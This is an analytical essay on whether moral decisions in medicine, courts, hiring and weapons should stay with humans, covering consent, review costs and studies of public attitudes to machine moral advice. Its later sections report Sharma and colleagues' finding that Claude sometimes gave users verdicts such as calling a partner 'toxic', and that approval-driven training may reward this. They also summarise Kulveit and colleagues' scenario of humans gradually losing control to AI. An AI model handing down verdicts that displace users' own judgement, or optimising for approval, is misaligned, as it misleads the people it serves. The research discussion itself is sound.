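No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. In 2019 they endorsed principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Later drafts of a possible agreement referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The convention's expert group on these weapons was due to report to the review conference in November 2026.

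Supporters of a binding treaty have also turned to the UN General Assembly, where 166 states voted in December 2024 for a resolution to continue the talks in New York, and three, including Russia, voted against it. Such resolutions show broad concern but are not legally binding.

National rules allow weapons more autonomy than the phrase "human control" suggests. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Its rules are looser for systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, because an operator may have only seconds to respond.

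The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people, and on those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. It would allow others under human supervision, with strict limits on their targets and on where and how long they are used. This proposal could allow a system that shoots down missiles but would ban one that targets soldiers, even if it made fewer mistakes than a human soldier.

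### Whether the medical argument carries over

A competent adult may refuse treatment that would save her life, so it would be odd if she could never accept a machine's decision about her cholesterol pills. Her consent is Utah's best defence against the argument that a human ought to decide, at least when that argument rests on something others owe her that she may waive, such as solidarity.

That defence depends on how freely patients consent. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors. A patient with little money and no doctor nearby may choose the AI because it is all she can get. She is no worse off than she was without it, but describing her choice as a preference for AI over doctors would be misleading.

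Employees are in an even weaker position. European regulators doubt that workers can normally consent freely to their employer's use of their data, because refusing may cost them their job. A jobseeker who declines automated screening may no longer be considered for the job. Article 22 addresses this by letting people demand human intervention even after they have consented.

A criminal defendant has no comparable choice, because he did not choose to be in court and the court judges him on behalf of the public. But two companies in a civil dispute can agree to let a private arbitrator decide it, and it is hard to see why they couldn't agree on a machine. A contract dispute therefore has more in common with a prescription renewal than with a murder trial, so the dividing line is not between medicine and law.

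The target of a weapon doesn't consent to being shot, whether a human soldier or a machine makes the decision, so the lack of consent can't by itself show that a human must decide. But it does mean the army can't use the easiest justification for a machine, that the target chose it, and has to justify the weapon by its results or by the rules of war. Someone who accepts Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's argument about acting for the right reasons will think this isn't enough.

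The man on the ventilator is more like the defendant than the patient renewing her pills, because he can't consent, ask for a human doctor, or ever appeal. His daughter might accept an AI decision on his behalf, but only if he would have accepted it, which somebody would also have to guess. If he had written before his heart stopped that he wanted the most accurate system to decide, the case for letting it decide would be much stronger, but UNESCO's rule contains no explicit exception for such a document.

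Two other considerations apply across the fields more easily than consent does: whether anyone can undo the decision, and whether someone can explain it to the person it affects or to the family. A patient can stop using a cream and an employer can reinstate a worker, but a court can only partly make up for years in prison, and nobody can reverse a death. Both considerations support having a human decide about the ventilator, in a capital trial and in an attack on people, whatever the patient, defendant or target might have agreed to.

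| Field | Decision covered | What the human must do | Main reason | Can the affected person choose AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, World Medical Association | Diagnosis and treatment | Review AI output and keep final authority | Ethical duty and patient safety | No, though AI may do some well-defined tasks alone |
| Insurance, California | Medical necessity | Review the record and decide each case | Accuracy and fairness | No |
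| Therapy, Illinois | Therapeutic decisions and conversations | Conduct the therapy | Protection from unqualified providers | No |
| Prescriptions, Utah | Renewals and some acne treatments | Check cases in advance at first, then samples | Access to care | Yes, after the first phase |
| Jobs and services, EU | Decisions with legal or similar effects | Take a real part, or intervene on request | Preventing errors and discrimination | Yes, by explicit consent |
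| Courts, China | Judgments | Decide the case and answer for it | Judicial responsibility | No |
| Weapons | Use of force | No binding rule specific to autonomy | Human accountability | No |

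## Whether humans can remain the only ones who decide

A law that reserves a decision for doctors does not guarantee that doctors will still be making it in twenty years. Legislators can repeal the law, hospitals can work around it, and doctors can sign whatever the software recommends. So even someone who is certain that moral decisions should stay with humans has to ask whether they can. The answer differs depending on whether the question is about humans' ability to decide, their authority to decide, or who decides in practice.

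### If a machine's verdicts match human ones

Suppose a hospital tests an AI system on 1,000 past cases and finds that it agrees with any given doctor 80% of the time, as often as the doctors agree with each other. It would then be hard to argue that only humans can make acceptable decisions, at least in cases like those.

But "matching human verdicts" is ambiguous when humans disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* notes that MedEthEx could at best match the one ethicist who trained it. The hospital's 80% has a similar problem. If the doctors split 60–40 over a case, a system that sides with the larger group looks normal, and its answer doesn't show that 40% of the doctors disagreed.

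Showing that an AI matches moral experts also proves little if there are no such experts. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume both that moral expertise exists and that engineers can build it into a machine. Neither assumption is safe, because philosophers still dispute what moral knowledge is.

If the machine's verdicts matched the doctors' perfectly, replacing the doctors would save time and money but would not improve decisions. In the algebra used earlier, *m* would equal *h*, so any extra worth *v* in having a person decide would be enough to keep the person. The quality of decisions becomes a reason to replace the doctors only when the machine's verdicts are better than theirs, which means the verdicts must differ.

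Even if only humans can make moral decisions, people can still lose control of the outcomes. On Véliz's and Sparrow's views, making a moral decision takes more than reaching a verdict. Whoever makes it must care about the reasons for it or be able to feel remorse, and today's machines can do neither. That may be right, but if software stops a ventilator, the patient dies whether or not the software's action counts as a decision.

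### What voting and jury service have in common

Institutions often reserve an act for certain people without claiming that nobody else could do it well. A 15-year-old who follows politics may understand an election better than her parents, but only they can vote. A law professor in the public gallery may weigh the evidence in a burglary trial better than the jurors, but only the jurors decide the verdict.

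Both rules depend on a person's standing more than on her skill. Voters have to live under the government they choose, and jurors act for the community in whose name the court punishes. The existence of someone more skilful is therefore no objection to either rule. Even if a program predicted every citizen's vote correctly, its prediction would not be an election, because nobody would have had the chance to take part or change their mind.

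A society could reserve decisions about life support for humans in the same way. It could accept that a machine would decide just as well and still hold that the choice belongs to the patient's family and the doctors who promised to care for him.

Such a rule is harder to enforce in a hospital than at a polling station. A vote has an effect only if the law counts it. If officials found that a machine had filled in a ballot, they would throw it away and the election would continue. But a ventilator stops whether a doctor or a program sends the signal. The law can punish the hospital afterwards, but it can't undo the act. Prescriptions fall in between, because a pharmacist will normally dispense only on a prescription that the law recognises. Utah could therefore let a machine renew prescriptions by agreeing to recognise the renewals.

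Reserving decisions for one group also has an uncomfortable history. Britain and the United States long kept women off juries and electoral rolls, and many defenders said women lacked the judgement to serve or vote. Campaigners could answer that this was false and that the exclusion wronged women. If today's machines have no interests, excluding them does not wrong them, though it may wrong patients who would have received better decisions.

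People can also keep the authority to decide after they have stopped using their own judgement. A voter who copies a newspaper's list of recommended candidates, for example, has still voted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same thing could happen to governments. Politicians would still pass the laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Elections would continue, but how people voted would have little effect on the important choices.

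### Two thousand moral choices a day

In an invented example, the software of a large hospital group makes 200,000 choices a day. It decides which patient's message a nurse reads first, which test result prompts a phone call and who gets a cancelled appointment. Suppose that 1% of these are moral decisions, for instance because two patients both need the appointment and the facts do not settle whose need should come first. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each one, the group needs:

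200,000 × 0.01 = 2,000 reviews

2,000 × 5 minutes = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours

That is 21 people working eight hours without a break, every day of the year. If each hour costs $60, the reviews cost about $10,000 a day, or $3.7 million a year. A group with only three reviewers could spend 43 seconds on each choice. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent far less time on a claim, but 43 seconds is still too short to read a patient's record.

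This calculation assumes that somebody already knows which 2,000 choices are the moral ones. Finding them by having people look at all 200,000 for ten seconds each would take 556 hours a day, so the group would probably let software flag them instead. Suppose the software flags 90% of the moral choices and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Each day, reviewers would receive 1,800 moral choices and 3,960 ordinary ones, which would take 480 hours to review, and the other 200 moral choices would go through without anyone seeing them. The software would also determine what counts as a moral choice, which people disagree about.

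Reviewing rules takes much less time than reviewing cases. If the 2,000 choices fall under 40 rules, a committee could spend four hours on each rule and finish in 160 hours, less time than it would need to review one day's cases. The committee would probably think more carefully too, but the software would then apply the rules to each patient, as the liver scheme does. This is acceptable to people who think it is enough for humans to choose the principles, but not to those who think each patient is owed another person's judgement.

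Rare decisions don't have this problem. If the group withdraws life support from five patients a week and spends three hours on each decision, that takes 15 hours a week. The volume of these decisions will never force a hospital to automate them, however much other work it automates.

Competition makes the cost of review matter more. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies which insist on strict human oversight will probably lose ground to companies that don't, and that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely. A hospital group that skipped the reviews in the example could use the $3.7 million to hire nurses or lower prices. Patients would notice the extra nurses but couldn't tell that the reviews had been skipped.

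Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning to do a task because they expect machines to take it over, sometimes long before the machines are ready. A medical school might cut its teaching on how to choose between patients because it expects software to make those choices. Ten years later, a hospital that wanted human reviewers might not find enough people who could do the job.

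### Values written into the models

Language models already make moral choices that no person reviews. Suppose the man's daughter asks a chatbot late at night whether she can make the doctors turn off his ventilator. It might explain her legal position, warn her against deciding while she is exhausted, or refuse to advise and suggest that she talk to the hospital. If it answers, it will also put some considerations first and leave others out. How the chatbot should respond to her is a moral question, and nobody at the company that built it will consider that question in her case.

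*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers often train models partly on artificial examples generated from a written specification or "constitution", citing one from OpenAI in 2025 and another by Askell and colleagues in 2026. Ratings from people who compare a model's answers also remain central to training. A model's values therefore come partly from the people who wrote the specification and partly from what many raters happened to like.

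The developers made the decision about the daughter only in the sense that a legislature decides a case when a judge applies a vague law. An instruction to be honest and caring leaves much more to interpret than an instruction never to reveal medical records. Honesty might require telling the daughter that her father will probably not wake, while care might suggest waiting until morning.

Developers cannot avoid the problem by leaving all values to the user, because respect for the user's values is itself a value that someone has to build in. That respect also has limits. Sharma and colleagues think people must discover their own values, and they argue against training assistants to embody "good" values chosen in advance. Yet they left conversations with malicious users out of their analysis because they thought a model should not help with harmful aims.

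Daniel Susskind distinguishes two moral tasks that people might keep. One is to have a person in the loop when a system does one thing, such as recommending criminal sentences. The other is to align the whole system with human values when it works across many areas. He observes that most alignment research assumes people should do the aligning, although OpenAI's 2022 plan ended with training AI systems to do alignment research.

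The philosopher Ruth Chang describes a common hope that human input at the critical points in a machine's work will align its decisions with human values. But keeping people involved in every case could take a lot of time, as the hospital group's 167 hours a day show. People would have to do most of the moral work before the cases arose, when they write and test the values that the system will apply.

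If alignment became the main moral task left to humans, very few people would do it. A hospital committee that gave too much weight to age would affect that hospital's patients, and other hospitals might do better. A company that made the same mistake in a widely used model would affect patients at every hospital using it, and doctors who compared those hospitals' practices might see nothing unusual.

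### Whether people want machines to decide

Reserving decisions for humans also depends on public support. In 2018, Bigman and Gray reported nine experiments in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. In four of them, each with about 240 Americans and Canadians, participants rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for either a human or a machine to make a decision.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
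|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery case, a boy faces permanent paralysis after a car accident. An operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate, and the boy dies. Participants objected more to the computer, although the choice and result were the same. Bigman and Gray found that the aversion persisted when decisions turned out well, so fear of bad outcomes does not fully explain it.

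They traced part of the gap to the belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Participants in the surgery and drone experiments read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" while the human had plenty, which encouraged that belief. But the parole experiment included no such description and had the largest gap of the four.

The aversion weakened when the machine only gave advice and a person made the final decision. Strong enough emphasis on the machine's expertise also weakened it. The aversion may also come from what people expect a machine to recommend. Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* reports four studies with 2,604 participants, who expected artificial advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones and distrusted more utilitarian advisers. Someone with that expectation might reconsider it after reading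 what a modern model writes.

### Advice as good as an expert's

In later studies, people read real advice from language models and often liked it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them whether a human or GPT-4 had written them. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that participants judged GPT-4's reasoning better than that of philosophy undergraduates, although they could tell which was which.

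Meincke and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a higher standard, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". They gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a model of style and asked it to answer 20 dilemmas from the column. Academics, clergy, business students and members of the public then rated the advice without knowing who had written it. The raters found GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful, but when they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The academics and clergy preferred it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split.

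The researchers then divided 642 other people into three groups to test how much the source mattered.

| What participants saw | Preferred the AI | Preferred the human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% | 72.6% |
| Both replies, with their sources | 46.8% | 53.2% |
| Both replies, without their sources | 53.7% | 46.3% |

The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% does not establish that reading good advice overcomes people's reluctance, because the first group said *whom* they would want advice from, while the others said *which reply* was more useful. A person can find the machine's reply more useful and still want to talk to a human. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only the comparison between the two groups who read the replies is a clean test. In that comparison, naming the source reduced the share of people who found the AI's reply more useful by about seven percentage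 points.

Advice can be useful without being right, and Meincke and colleagues note that participants may have been responding partly to smooth writing. Their dilemmas, which included infidelity and moving someone's unattended beach gear, were also very different from decisions about life support. Cues other than writing style may matter in hospitals. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites healthcare research in which people's willingness to follow a machine's ethical recommendation depended on how intelligent it seemed, and its voice could affect that impression. A company could therefore make its adviser more persuasive without improving the advice.

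Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations might let people consider the arguments before learning where they came from, but warn that this raises questions about manipulation. The risk seems too great for the man's daughter. If she agreed to withdraw treatment and later learned that software had written the advice that persuaded her, she might doubt the decision for years.

### Machines that enforce moral rules

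People may be more comfortable with a machine that enforces moral rules than with one that makes them. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) tested this in five experiments in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* In one, participants read about a bank where either an AI or an executive made sure staff followed ethical rules. Participants rated the bank 5.24 out of 7 with the AI and 4.21 with the executive, mainly because they were less suspicious that the AI had hidden motives.

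The comparison favoured the AI because participants knew that the bank paid its executives according to profit. In another experiment, the researchers told people that the overseer, human or AI, had previously put money before ethics. Both lost support, but the AI kept its small lead.

The fifth experiment asked 302 Americans to compare an AI with a human on a scale from 0 (favouring the human) to 100 (favouring the AI). The average was 46.9 for enforcing rules that a clothing company had already adopted, and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. People were therefore less opposed to an AI enforcing rules than to one setting them, but on average they still slightly favoured the human as enforcer.

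A machine that enforces rules could help keep decisions with humans. A hospital could program its systems to block any order to withdraw life support until two doctors had each recorded their own reasons. But enforcing a vague rule requires making decisions. A system that enforced "withdraw treatment only when it is futile" would have to apply some standard of futility, which is what the doctors and the family disagree about.

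### Asking a chatbot for a verdict

People's behaviour may matter more than what they tell researchers. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used another Claude model to look for conversations in which users handed their moral judgements to the chatbot. In a severe case, a user might say "I only trust your ethical guidance".

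Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have between 10,000 and 100,000 severe cases daily. In moderate and severe cases, users typically asked the chatbot directly for a verdict, often on a partner or relative, and seldom argued with the answer. In some replies, the chatbot called a partner "toxic" or told the user to leave.

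The researchers found no confirmed case of a user adopting a moral judgement that was not truly their own. This is weak reassurance, because their method could detect such a case only if the user came to recognise it and said so in the same conversation. They did find users who sent messages the chatbot had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe risks more approval than average. If companies train models on such approval, they may reward the model for giving verdicts when it should be helping people reach their own. Two of the four researchers who reported this worked at Anthropic, whose product they were studying. In users' feedback, risky conversations of all kinds became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not say why.

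None of these users had formally given up any authority. The woman who asks whether to leave her husband still has the authority to decide. She may have good reasons to ask, and Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone is not always harmful. But a public that objects to machines making moral decisions can gradually hand many of its own decisions to them by asking what to do.

### Gradual loss of control or lasting reservation

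Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system trying to seize power. In their view, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, other states might become more like these oil states.

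Hospitals rely on the same informal check. A nurse who thinks withdrawing treatment is wrong can refuse to take part, call a senior doctor or tell the family. No policy lists her as a safeguard, but a doctor who gives the order knows she has to be willing to help. Software that carried out the order would remove her from the process, even if a doctor still had to sign it.

On this forecast, resisting is hard because the pressures reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in ways that allow more automation. Kulveit and colleagues say this process could end in human extinction and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

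*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The scenarios' account of competition also applies more strongly to some institutions than to others. An insurer that reviews claims slowly may lose customers to a faster one, unless the law requires every insurer to review them, but a criminal court can't lose defendants to a faster court. Countries do compete, but letting doctors take an afternoon to decide whether to withdraw life support won't cause a country to lose a war.

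The opposite forecast is that law and public preference will keep humans making the gravest decisions for a long time. These decisions are rare enough for people to make them properly, and people would notice if a machine took one over. Before reading any advice, most people in the 2026 experiment wanted a human adviser. Doctors and judges also have organisations that will defend their role, and a law stays in force until there are enough votes to change it.

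This forecast has weaknesses too. Preferences can weaken as people get used to AI, a hospital can satisfy many laws just by having a person sign off, and exceptions can expand, as Utah's did from prescription renewals to new prescriptions.

Both forecasts could come true, for different decisions. A country might still require a doctor and a relative to agree before anyone turns off a ventilator, while software decides who gets the intensive care bed, when the family meets the doctors and what to include in the summary of the patient's record. Those earlier choices might leave the doctor and the relative little to decide.

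A hospital could guard against this without reviewing 2,000 choices a day. If about 20 automated choices shape each of its five weekly decisions to withdraw life support, a person would have 100 choices to check each week. Spending five minutes checking each one against the full record would take 500 minutes, or about one working day. These checks would cover the summary that left out what the man had told his nurse.
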